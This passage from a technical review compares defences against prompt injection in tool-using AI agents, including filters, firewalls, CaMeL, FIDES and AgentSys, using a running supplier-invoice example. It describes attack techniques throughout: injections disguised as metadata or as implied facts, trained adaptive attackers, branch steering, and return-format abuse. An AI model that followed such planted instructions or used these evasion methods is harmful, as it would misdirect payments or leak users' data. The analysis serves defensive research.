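| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Tool-input | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Tool-output | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The tool-output firewall stopped every attack by itself, so adding the tool-input firewall could not improve security. The addition lowered benign utility by another 16 points. The tool-input firewall might have helped against a harder attack.

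The researchers took results like these partly as evidence that the benchmarks were too easy. They also found faults in the scoring. In some AgentDojo cases, the attack text overwrites information the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could finish the task. One check fails an agent that sends the right message if it also sends a second one. Correcting such faults raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

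Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forces the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counts their use as a successful attack. When the agent chose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, does not measure usefulness, so a filter that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then built a harder test on AgentDojo's Slack suite. It has three stages, and each later stage is tried only where the earlier ones failed. The first is a standard AgentDojo attack. The second uses seven fixed templates that disguise the injection as harmless metadata, sometimes alongside an obvious decoy. In the third, an attacking model that knows the defence revises its text over ten rounds.

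PromptArmor let through 75.5% of these attacks, with 64 percentage points coming from the fixed templates. The tool-output firewall let through 30.0%, with 12.5 points from the templates and 17.5 from the attacking model. The researchers attribute the difference to rewriting, which depends less on spotting suspicious wording. That seems plausible, since a deletion filter passes on everything it fails to recognise. But they developed both the firewall and the attacks, and ten rounds is few compared with the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

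### One attacker against filters and prompts

Filters and in-context defences are hard to compare when each study uses its own model, tasks and attacks. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences with the same model, tasks and attacks. Its attack, also called PISmith and used by Peng and colleagues on SecOPD, trains an attacking model by rewarding it whenever the defended model carries out an injection. Almost every attempt fails against a strong defence, and ordinary training tends to get stuck on a few repetitive texts. PISmith counters this by encouraging variety while successes are rare and giving each success extra weight.

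The attacker trained on 100 question-answering examples and was then tested on 13 sets of tasks, including summarising and working with long documents. Its goals included making the model insert a phishing link, advertise a product or falsely report that a server had failed. Every defence used Qwen3 4B. In the table, the static attack combines several known tricks, and the task score is the average accuracy without an attack.

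| Type | Defence | Task score | Static ASR | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.74 | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| In-context | Sandwiching | 0.74 | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| In-context | Warning | 0.73 | 83% | 92% | 99% |
| Deletion | PromptArmor | 0.74 | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| Deletion | DataFilter | 0.63 | 22% | 49% | 71% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 0.72 | 22% | 82% | 92% |
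| Detector | PromptGuard | 0.66 | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| Detector | Data Sentinel | 0.55 | 12% | 52% | 63% |

Every filter did better than either prompt against the static attack, but much of that advantage disappeared against an attacker trained on the defence. PromptArmor and the warning did no better against this attacker than no defence at all. Only DataFilter and Data Sentinel brought single-attempt success down to around half, and they also harmed ordinary work the most.

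The averages make DataFilter and Data Sentinel look better than they are, because part of their apparent protection comes from withholding text that the model needed. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, DataFilter left the task score almost untouched at 0.99, and PISmith succeeded in 67% of single attempts. On passage retrieval, where the model must find the right passage in a long document, PISmith succeeded only 5% of the time, but DataFilter cut the task score from 1.00 to 0.34 even without an attack. The pattern was the same for Data Sentinel, where attacks succeeded 83% of the time on SQuAD and 2% on passage retrieval, but the task score on passage retrieval was 0.08.

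PromptArmor might do better with another guard model, given how much its results varied between guards in the tests by Shi and colleagues. The attacks in this comparison also targeted written answers, not tool calls. The seven defences did not include PISanitizer, although all four of PISmith's developers had worked on it, so the comparison did not test PISanitizer's claim that evasion is self-defeating against PISmith.

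### Misleading the filter's own model

A language model that filters text has to read it. In PromptArmor, the guard's context window holds the developer's instructions followed by the supplier's email, and the boundary between them is no firmer than in the acting model. The guard therefore relies on its own in-context defence, a prompt that presents the email as something to inspect.

Shi and colleagues argue that the guard model can detect injections well even though it can be vulnerable to them itself. GPT-4.1 carried out about 55% of the attacks as the undefended agent but missed almost none as the guard. The guard's task is easier because it only has to look for instructions, and the attacks are written for an agent with tools. An attacker who knows about the guard can write an injection that targets both models, and the later results suggest that this works.

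The firewall study found rewriting harder to get past than deletion, but a rewriting filter can do more harm when it fails. PromptArmor's guard can let an injection through or cause legitimate text to be deleted, but it cannot add words to the email. A rewriting filter writes everything the acting model will read, so an injection that takes control of it could replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's, with nothing suspicious left around it.

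PISanitizer is unusual because its model is meant to follow the attacker's instructions. The filter discards the model's output, so the attacker gains nothing by controlling that output and has to influence the model's attention pattern instead.

### What honest text costs

A false positive is clean text that a filter treats as an injection. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, a DeBERTa classifier from the company Protect AI wrongly flagged 28.4% of clean tool results. Agents usually need several results to finish a task, so these errors add up. If a filter flags each clean result with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n results is

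1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With four results, that comes to 74% for the DeBERTa classifier and about 2% for PromptArmor with GPT-4.1. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that adding a classifier like the DeBERTa one cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 83.0% to 41.5% on AgentDojo and from 51.7% to 6.9% on τ-bench, which tests longer conversational tasks.

Even a very accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one tool result in 1,000 contains an injection. Out of 100,000 results, PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 would catch nearly all of the 100 attacks, but at its measured false-positive rate it would also flag about 560 clean results. A false-positive rate measured on one kind of text may not apply to another. Data Sentinel flagged only 0.1% of clean results on AgentDojo, but every clean long document in the PISanitizer tests.

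False positives also occur mainly in text that resembles an attack, which in office work is often the text that matters. PISanitizer reduced GPT-4o's benign utility on AgentDojo from 0.82 to 0.71. Geng and colleagues examined the 13 affected cases and found that 11 contained legitimate instructions that the task depended on, including a request to pay by bank transfer to a given account. PISanitizer removes all instructions because it cannot check whether they are legitimate. Wen and colleagues likewise found that sanitising everything made AgentSys less useful.

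A rewriting filter can reduce utility even with no recorded false positives. Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted none for the tool-output firewall, but benign utility fell by nine points. They examined nine tasks that got worse in at least two of three runs, and attributed the decline to missing content in two and to mistakes by the agent in seven. The agent had done better on those seven tasks without the firewall, so the firewall's rewording may have contributed to the mistakes.

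Geng and colleagues suggest that in such cases the filter could instead flag the instruction and let the clerk or a fixed security policy decide whether to allow the payment.

### What gets through

A filter lets through the injections that look least like injections, and an in-context defence behind it has to deal with those.

Some attacks get past classifiers by putting ordinary instructions in new wording. On SQuAD, PIGuard and PromptGuard both stopped the combined static attack every time, but PISmith's single attempts succeeded against them 92% and 97% of the time, respectively. The attacker's goals were the same in both tests, so PISmith got past the classifiers by changing the wording.

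Others imply what the model should do without telling it to. In Yin and colleagues' published examples, the attacks on PromptArmor and DataFilter read largely as information. They describe a recent change in the rules, or explain what any correct answer must now contain. In the supplier's email, such an attack might be a remark that a copy of the month's invoices is normally sent to an outside address when payments go out. A filter looking for commands may treat the remark as background, and a model told to ignore instructions in the email could also fail to recognise it as an instruction.

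Finally, a false statement can mislead a model without containing an instruction. Geng and colleagues give the example of a web page that describes a malicious software package as the best one available. A model asked to recommend a package may repeat the claim, and PISanitizer finds no instruction to remove. In another test, the attacker planted both an instruction and some data. PISanitizer reduced attack success from 75% to zero, but the task score recovered only to 0.67, compared with 0.76 without an attack, because some of the planted data remained. A bare false account number in the supplier's email would also pass the filter, which can't identify it as false without outside information.

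## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

Unlike a filter, context isolation does not depend on recognising injections, because it treats the supplier's whole email as suspect.

### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into an acting model and an isolated reader model, with an ordinary program called the controller between them. Only the acting model can use tools, because Willison assumed that an attacker could take over the reader at any moment.

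When the acting model requests the latest email, the controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1 and returns only the name. The acting model can then request a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the reader, stores the summary as VAR2 and again returns only the name. The acting model can have the controller display VAR2 to the user without reading the email or the summary.

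Willison allowed one exception. If the reader picks from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the model that acts. That model sees only a name for any other output, since an injection can make the reader repeat the injection in its output.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and worse to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through undoes the protection. The pattern also doesn't prevent the reader from returning the attacker's value, as it did with the supplier's account number. Willison (2025) retells another example, from a team at Google DeepMind, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and an injection in some meeting notes replaces Bob's address.

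### The supplier's email in CaMeL

The DeepMind team's own design, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and adds tags, called capabilities, to each value. The tags list the value's sources and the people who may read it.

Suppose the clerk asks for a payment of £1,200 to Hartley Supplies, using the account number in its latest email. The acting model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

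```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Hartley Supplies")
account = ask_reader("Find the account number",
                     email, output=AccountNumber)
prepare_transfer(recipient=account, amount=1200)
```

It writes the program before any tool runs, so nothing in the email can influence it. An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, then works through the lines:

1. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from an outsider.
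2. It gives the email and the question to the isolated reader. The reader may try to obey a planted request to forward the clerk's other invoices, but it has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an account number from it. The variable `account` inherits the email's tags.
3. Before the transfer, it runs the policy for that tool. A policy is a small function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. If the policy demands a recipient from a trusted source, the interpreter blocks the transfer or asks the clerk to approve it.

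The injection can't add a line to the program, so the other invoices stay where they are. It can still change the number in `account`, and then only the policy can stop the payment.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a policy of this kind, which forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Its extension of CaMeL checks the policy before the program runs, by searching every path through the code for a violation. The clerk's program would fail this check, because its code shows that the recipient comes from the reader. The acting model is then given the path that violates the policy and can try another plan, perhaps one that takes the account number from the firm's own records.

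The same policy also blocks payment to an honest supplier, because the tags record where a number came from, not whether it is correct. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that people constantly asked for approval may start approving everything.

### Labels in FIDES

CaMeL's acting model plans once, whereas Microsoft's FIDES is designed for an agent that decides on each step as it goes (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). Every piece of data carries an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. A value that draws on several others is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read all of them may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cy may read one document, and Ben, Cy and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cy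 may read a summary of both.

The acting model's context has a label too, which changes to untrusted as soon as untrusted text enters the context. To prevent this, FIDES moves the untrusted parts of a tool result into variables and leaves the rest visible. The acting model can pass a variable to a tool, ask the isolated reader about it, or open it, which gives the context the stricter label.

A program checks the labels before every call. A consequential call, such as a payment, requires a trusted context, and the policy can also require trusted arguments. The program allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

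For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Explicit secrecy means that

if d₁ =ᴸ d₂, then g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂)

where =ᴸ means that someone who sees only the public data can't distinguish the two. Because g stays fixed, the property ignores what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of steps. It also ignores timing and message size. A stronger property would cover the choice of steps, but it would forbid nearly every public action after the agent had read anything secret.

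| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-LLM pattern | Untrusted text cannot change which tools the acting model calls | The values that go into the calls |
| CaMeL without policies | Every call follows the program written from the trusted request | The values, and the choice between branches of the program |
| CaMeL with policies | In addition, every call satisfies the policy on its arguments | Whatever the policy permits |
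| FIDES | Every call satisfies the policy on labels, and secrets do not flow directly to people who may not read them | Inferences from the agent's choice of steps, and untrusted values if the policy accepts them |

These guarantees assume that the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools themselves are trustworthy, and that the labels and policies are correct. The software can also be flawed. CaMeL's interpreter, for example, can leave a trusted tag on a variable whose value depends on an untrusted condition, particularly when the program skips the branch that would have changed the variable. Garby and colleagues found this flaw, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) discusses it.

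### What isolation costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives benign utility for FIDES and for a basic agent that reads everything, each with and without policy checks.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
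| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The FIDES paper emphasises that FIDES beats a basic agent under the same checks by 8 points on average. But a basic agent with no checks averages about 84% over the four suites, compared with 50% for FIDES. A better model narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1 and no policy checks, FIDES was only 6.3% behind the basic agent.

A static attack succeeded 152 times against the basic agent, 21 times against FIDES without its checks, and never against FIDES with its checks. Without the checks, the acting model could read the hidden text in a variable and continue to act, so the guarantee comes from the checks and not from hiding the text.

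The count of zero successful attacks also depends on how the researchers counted. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but the researchers excluded them after inspection. Across all the agents, they excluded cases such as calls that a policy had blocked, actions that a policy allowed, and attacks that altered some text without altering what the agent did. They also labelled data fields as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targets them, which nobody running a real inbox would know in advance.

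Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL and FIDES lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% in the original papers. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. It lowered utility by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

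*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a worse trade-off between security and utility for CaMeL on newly generated attack cases. CaMeL had the lowest ASR, at 2.5% compared with 17.5% for the undefended agent, but its utility was only 27.5%. PromptArmor, the filter that deletes suspected instructions, had an ASR of 7.5% and a utility of 90%. The reported rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of about 40 cases, so CaMeL could have stopped just two more attacks than PromptArmor. The difference in utility is much too large to come from a few cases.

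### Planning on what the email says

The main objection to strict isolation is that an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do. If the clerk writes "deal with whatever Hartley's email asks for", a program written before anyone opens the email can't contain the right steps.

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, solves it whatever the data are, and data dependent otherwise. They classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as data dependent, 16 of them in the banking and Slack suites. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that data dependence caused most of CaMeL's failures on legitimate tasks. A tool's result showed that another step was necessary, but the program did not include that step.

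One response is to write the alternatives into the program beforehand. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this to agents that operate a screen. Its programs can test a hypothesis about what is on the screen and branch on the result, without showing the screen to the acting model. The paper calls the weakness of this approach branch steering. An attacker who draws a fake button can push the agent into a branch that is valid but wrong. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) leaves open how to recover from a state that no branch covers.

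FIDES can instead show the acting model a very small part of the data. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any recent email requests a meeting. The reader answers yes or no, and the acting model opens only that answer. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the details into a variable, which the acting model passes to the calendar without opening it.

Neither reply helps with the clerk's open-ended request, because nobody can list the options in advance. Kolluri and colleagues handle such tasks by involving the user. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES, but its acting model receives the labels and policies and uses them to plan. When it needs to read an untrusted email, it can ask the user to endorse the email, which relabels the text as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals.

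They also object to how earlier studies measured the drawbacks of isolation. Those studies compared an isolated agent working alone with an undefended agent that could make payments and send messages without approval, but many real products ask before consequential actions. With o3-mini as the model, the basic agent finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. This is a fair argument for isolation in products that would otherwise ask every time, but a weaker one for agents that people already allow to act alone.

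So the objection still applies to open-ended tasks. The agent can complete them only if a person takes responsibility for the text or for each action that follows from it.

### What crosses the boundary

All of these designs let something through from the untrusted side. A value with N possible contents can carry at most log₂ N bits of information, which gives a rough scale:

| Returned value | Possible contents | Capacity | What an attacker in control of the reader can do |
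|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | Choose between two planned branches |
| One of eight listed actions | 8 | 3 bits | Choose any action on the list |
| Eight-digit account number | 10⁸ | About 27 bits | Direct the payment to any account |
| 200 characters of free text | 27²⁰⁰, using only letters and spaces | About 950 bits | Write a complete instruction |

FIDES builds this scale into its labels, so a policy can let an untrusted yes/no answer influence a payment but refuse an untrusted string. The labels record an answer's type but not the number of answers, and two yes/no answers combined are still labelled yes/no. Twenty-seven such answers can encode any eight-digit number, so a program that queries the reader in a loop may let through more information than its labels suggest.

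Capacity is also a poor measure of harm. If the program pays as soon as the reader classifies an invoice as genuine, a single bit is enough to release the money. The scale does show where a returned value becomes able to instruct a model. A free string can instruct the acting model to forward the invoices, which an account number can't do even if it is wrong.

That matters only if a model reads the string. In CaMeL, a summary can go into an outgoing message without entering the acting model's context. The danger returns when the recipient is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's reader summarised the records, and its program pasted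 the summary into a request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that included sending the email to the outside address.

They then divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used CaMeL, and all the remaining successful attacks passed from one agent to another in this way. Sending untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving agent's acting model can't read reduced the rate to zero. On AssetOpsBench, the extra channel lowered utility by another 3.2 points.

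### Three places for an in-context defence

An in-context defence in the isolated reader works on the whole email, or whatever the filter has left of it. Suppose the email gives the supplier's real account number and also contains a planted line telling the model to return a different one. A reader that ignores the line returns the right number. The type check can't distinguish the two numbers because both have the correct format, and the policy can't because both have the same tags.

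Tests of defences on their own suggest that defensive prompts may do little to protect the reader. In the question-answering tests by Yin and colleagues, which resemble the reader's work more closely than AgentDojo does, sandwiching and warnings did almost nothing against the trained attacker. Those tests used a small model, but CaMeL's designers suggest a small model for the reader too, possibly on the user's own machine. That would be cheaper and more private, but the model might be about as easy to fool. However, many of the attacks tried to insert something like a phishing link, which would not fit in an account-number field. Training such as SecPO did much better against adaptive attacks and may help the reader more than extra prompt text.

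A developer can also apply the defence to strings that the reader returns to the acting model, for instance by putting markers around a summary of the supplier's request. An attacker must then get the reader to reproduce the injection and get the acting model to follow the reproduced text. If the reader paraphrases, the attacker has less control over the final wording, although a reader that the attacker fully controls could copy out a prepared text.

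The markers' importance depends on what the acting model may do after reading the string. In FIDES, opening an untrusted string blocks later payments, so the markers mainly protect the task itself and any calls that need no trusted context. The markers matter more if the text has been relabelled as trusted. A clerk using Prudentia might endorse an email without noticing the injection in it. Costa and colleagues also mention that a system could upgrade a document's label after a prompt-injection classifier has passed it, though they warn that this could dilute the guarantee. In both cases, the acting model reads any missed injection with its full permissions, and the in-context defence may be the only thing stopping the injection from triggering a payment.

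Finally, a developer can defend the acting model itself, by adding a standing warning to its prompt or using a model trained to resist injections. In strict CaMeL these defences have almost nothing to defend against, because the prompt contains the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the email. A warning could help if one of the design's assumptions fails, for example if the clerk pastes part of an email into the request, an attacker supplies a tool description, or a bug lets a result into the prompt. However, some prompting defences reduced utility when tested alone, and that loss could outweigh the benefit of having a backup.

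Prudentia's prompt improves results by giving the acting model the labels and policies that apply, so that the model can avoid plans the checks would block. This information does not make the model better at ignoring an injection.

### A false account number

Suppose a fraudster has broken into Hartley's mailbox and sends an ordinary invoice with the fraudster's account number at the bottom. The email asks for payment, as every invoice does, and contains nothing else that resembles an instruction.

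The email passes the filter, and the reader returns the false account number in it, which has the right type. An in-context defence makes no difference because the email contains no instruction to disregard, so even a reader that resisted every injection would return that number. SecPO's training target, the response to an email without its injection, would also be the false number.

The case gets harder if the email quotes an older message with a different account and adds "please use our new account from June". A reader that treats the line as an instruction and ignores it might return the old number. That number is correct if a fraudster wrote the line but wrong if Hartley has changed banks, and no training on wording can teach the reader to tell these cases apart.

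CaMeL and FIDES can stop this payment only with a policy that checks where the recipient's account number came from. The low attack rates in the published tests do not show that this check works, because Costa and colleagues used policies that did not check tool arguments, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies. Both set-ups would have allowed an otherwise correct transfer with a false account number.

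With the stricter policy, the system stops and asks the clerk, who sees a plausible account number from a familiar sender. To answer correctly, the clerk has to check the account number outside the email, for example against the firm's list of verified accounts or by ringing Hartley on a phone number already on file.

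## Attack success measured as layers are added

A false account number with no instruction attached gets past every layer that judges wording. Most injections do contain an instruction, and for those it is useful to measure how many attacks each added layer stops. Wen and colleagues came closest to a published layer-by-layer count with AgentSys, a system released in February 2026 that combines context isolation with a filter and a model that vets tool calls. They measured attack success with different parts switched off.

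### How AgentSys handles the email

Whenever the acting model in AgentSys calls a tool, it also declares a return format that lists the fields to return and their types. For Hartley's email, that might be one string field, `account_number`. The format is fixed before the tool runs, so nothing in the email can widen it.

A short-lived worker then serves as the isolated reader. Its fresh context window contains the email, the format and a list of the tool calls so far, but not the clerk's request. After the worker fills in the fields, the system discards its context.

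CaMeL's reader has no tools, but an AgentSys worker can call them, because finding a value sometimes takes several steps. If Hartley's email says that the bank details are in an attachment, the worker can open the attachment, and a second worker reads it. Because workers can call tools, one under an attacker's control can try to forward the clerk's invoices itself.

To guard against this, a validator, which is also a language model, approves or refuses any worker's call with outside effects, such as sending or deleting something. It receives the clerk's request, the list of calls so far and the proposed call, but no tool results. Forwarding invoices has nothing to do with preparing a payment to Hartley, so the validator should refuse. An attacker who controls the worker can still put text in the arguments of the proposed call, which the validator reads. Wen and colleagues' argument that injections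 can't influence the validator because it never reads the email is therefore slightly too strong.

After a refusal, a sanitiser deletes anything in the email that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again on the cleaned text with the same return format. If this keeps failing, the acting model gets an error message. The full system therefore filters an email only after a worker has read it and tried something suspicious.

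The validator does not check read-only calls or any call the acting model makes, including the payment. The check on returned values is also looser than CaMeL's. Ordinary code accepts any valid JSON object without enforcing the declared types, so an attacker could put a whole sentence in the account number field.

### Early injections

AgentSys is a response to what Wen and colleagues call attack persistence, the repeated reading of an injection that stays in the context window. They measured attack success on undefended agents by the length of the task and the round in which the injection arrived:

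| Tool calls in the task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.87% | 0% | | |
| 3 | 40.26% | 35.00% | 0% | |
| 4 | 60.53% | 15.38% | 5.88% | 0% |

Earlier injections succeed more often, and first-round injections succeed more often in longer tasks. Both patterns fit persistence, but the way task length is counted may explain part of them. The last figure in every row is zero, which is unavoidable if length is the number of calls the agent actually made, because an injection in the last result needs another call to succeed. A successful attack would then also lengthen the task, so it would be counted in a row for longer tasks.

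Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed an injection in the first, second or third tool result of 20 tasks that each take three calls. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in 60% of trials when the injection was in the first result, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. But in 13 of the 20 second-position trials, the agent finished before reaching the injection. When the agent did reach it, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 trials for the first position, 4 of 7 for the second and 2 of 7 for the third. Most of the drop from the first position to the second therefore comes from agents that never read the injection. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed no injection at any position.

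Neither study deletes the injection after one decision and compares the results, which would test repeated reading directly. Early injections are clearly more dangerous in these agents, but the reason is less certain. The tests also stop at the end of a task. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that AgentDojo does not measure persistence across sessions, where an agent saves an injection in long-term memory and loads it later. Discarding a worker's context would not prevent that if the returned value carried the injection.

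### One layer at a time

Wen and colleagues ran the following configurations on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini and the benchmark's standard static attack:

| Configuration | Benign utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| Spotlighting alone | 59.85% | 35.22% |
| Sandwiching alone | 63.23% | 14.69% |
| Validator and sanitiser, no isolation | 62.49% | 8.62% |
| Isolation alone | 56.10% | 2.19% |
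| Isolation and validator | 57.66% | 1.54% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.36% | 0.78% |
| Isolation, every tool result sanitised | 50.85% | 0.18% |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 0.00% |

Isolation makes the biggest difference, removing about 93% of successful attacks by itself. The validator and sanitiser without isolation leave 8.62%. Sandwiching halves attack success. Attack success is higher with spotlighting than with no defence, although an increase of that size could be due to chance.

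The configuration that sanitises everything puts the filter in front of the worker and drops the validator. It is the closest match to an agent with both outer layers. It leaves an in-context defence almost nothing to stop, but its benign utility is 13.5 points lower than the full system's. Each overall rate is an unweighted average of the rates in the four suites, so one success among the 140 travel cases would be enough to produce 0.18%.

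In the same comparison, the blocking classifier PIGuard let through 0.85% of attacks, about as few as full AgentSys. But the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained beat PIGuard in 82% of single attempts, though on a different model and different tasks.

CaMeL's 0% attack success rate also depends on the attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) focuses on injections that tamper with the user's own task, and reports success rates of 1.0% to 1.7% against CaMeL across models. The policies required values such as recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields. Average task completion without an attack was only 13.3%.

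Wen and colleagues say that AgentSys slightly improves benign utility, from 63.54% to 64.36% when averaged over suites. However, AgentSys completed fewer tasks in total than the undefended agent, 64 of 97 compared with 66. It completed 27 tasks in Workspace, the largest suite, compared with 33 for the undefended agent, but did better in the smaller Slack and travel suites.

The full system also did eight points better than isolation alone when there were no attacks, which is odd because the validator can only refuse calls and the sanitiser has no injections to remove. Perhaps the restart lets a worker recover from its mistakes, or perhaps the runs simply vary. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

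Restrictive defences can also appear to reduce utility less on AgentDojo than on AgentDyn, where tasks depend more on outside instructions. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, Wen and colleagues measured a benign utility of 58.48% for DRIFT, a defence that checks tool calls against a plan. On AgentDyn with the same model, *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 18.3% for DRIFT and 46.7% for an undefended agent.

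### Attacks on the return format

An attacker who knows how AgentSys works can aim at the returned object, because it is the part of the worker's output that reaches the acting model. Wen and colleagues wrote an injection telling the worker to add an extra field, with the attacker's text in it, to whatever it was about to return. They also used PAIR, a method in which an attacking model revises its text after each failure. The numbers of successful attacks below follow from the percentages they report for each suite:

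| Suite | Cases | Standard attack | Extra field | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Slack | 105 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Travel | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Workspace | 560 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 949 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Reported average ASR | | 0.78% | 1.43% | 2.06% |

Wen and colleagues say the benchmark has 629 cases, but AgentSys's percentages fit only the larger set of 949. The undefended agent's workspace result, 17.92%, fits the older set of 629. The two systems therefore seem to have been tested on partly different cases, though this can't explain the gap between 30.66% and 0.78%.

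Nearly all of the increase under adaptive attack is in the banking suite, where the user and the attacker often both want a payment. The published results don't separate attacks that got an instruction through to the acting model from attacks that made the worker return a false value. An in-context defence in the acting model might stop the injected instruction, but a defence against the false value would have to act in the worker.

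The adaptive tests were also fairly mild. PAIR's original paper claimed jailbreaks "in twenty queries", while the search attack that Nasr and colleagues used could continue for 800. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a sandwich defence leaked a secret in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and in 3.8% over 277, so the length of a test can matter a great deal. Wen and colleagues also designed their manual attack for the return format, not to make a harmful call look reasonable to the validator. The results are encouraging, but a determined attacker might do considerably better.

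### Two other layered systems

*CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also measures the effect of adding layers, but its three layers are all parts of one filter. The filter looks for injections in program code, where attackers can hide them in comments, text strings, variable names or decoy code. The first layer uses pattern rules to catch the obvious cases. The second uses a small language model to look for fragments that are improbable in their context. The third replaces each suspicious fragment in turn with something neutral and measures how far the small model's prediction shifts. A large shift suggests the fragment was steering the model.

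Detection improved with each layer. The replacement test was the strongest single layer and the slowest. With the whole filter in place, attack success fell from 27.11% to 7.72% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 18.32% to 5.81% on GPT-5.1 Codex mini and from 24.14% to 8.28% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The filter also lowered the pass rate for benign code on one programming benchmark by 6.23 points.

An attacker can defeat the replacement test by planting several copies of the same fragment, because the others still steer the model after one is replaced. Planting copies reduced the detection score from 0.82 to 0.62. Cheng and colleagues label this score inconsistently, but if it is the area under the ROC curve, as the table's heading indicates, guessing would score 0.5. They did not report attack success for the adaptive attacks, so the figures of 6% to 8% apply only to attackers who do not adapt to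 the filter. CodeSentinel is useful evidence that filters benefit from combining different kinds of check, but it has no isolated reader.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a team of six agents that analyse financial documents. Each agent had a prompt telling it to reject unauthorised requests, and 31.2% of attacks succeeded. Paul and Nandy then added four layers: signatures on messages between agents, a filter at each agent's boundary, tool permissions limited to each agent's role, and a monitor for unusual message traffic. They report that 4.2% of attacks succeeded with all four in place. For injections in tool results, the filter alone reduced the success rate from 43% to 9.5%, and all four layers reduced it to 4.6%.

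These numbers are weaker evidence than the AgentSys ablation. The combined rates for the four categories of attack are 3.8%, 4.6%, 1.2% and 3.4%. Weighting them by the number of attack types in each category gives 3.2%, not the reported 4.2%, although the same calculation reproduces the 31.2% baseline. Paul and Nandy used 50 texts for each attack type and revised them to beat the prompts, but not the four added layers. They don't report benign utility. The defensive prompts stayed on throughout, so the study can't show how many more attacks would have succeeded without them.

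### In-context defences behind an outer layer

No AgentSys configuration adds spotlighting, sandwiching or special training on top of isolation. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tests every combination of three layers, but on chatbots rather than agents. No published experiment seems to compare attack success with and without an in-context defence in an agent that has an isolated reader.

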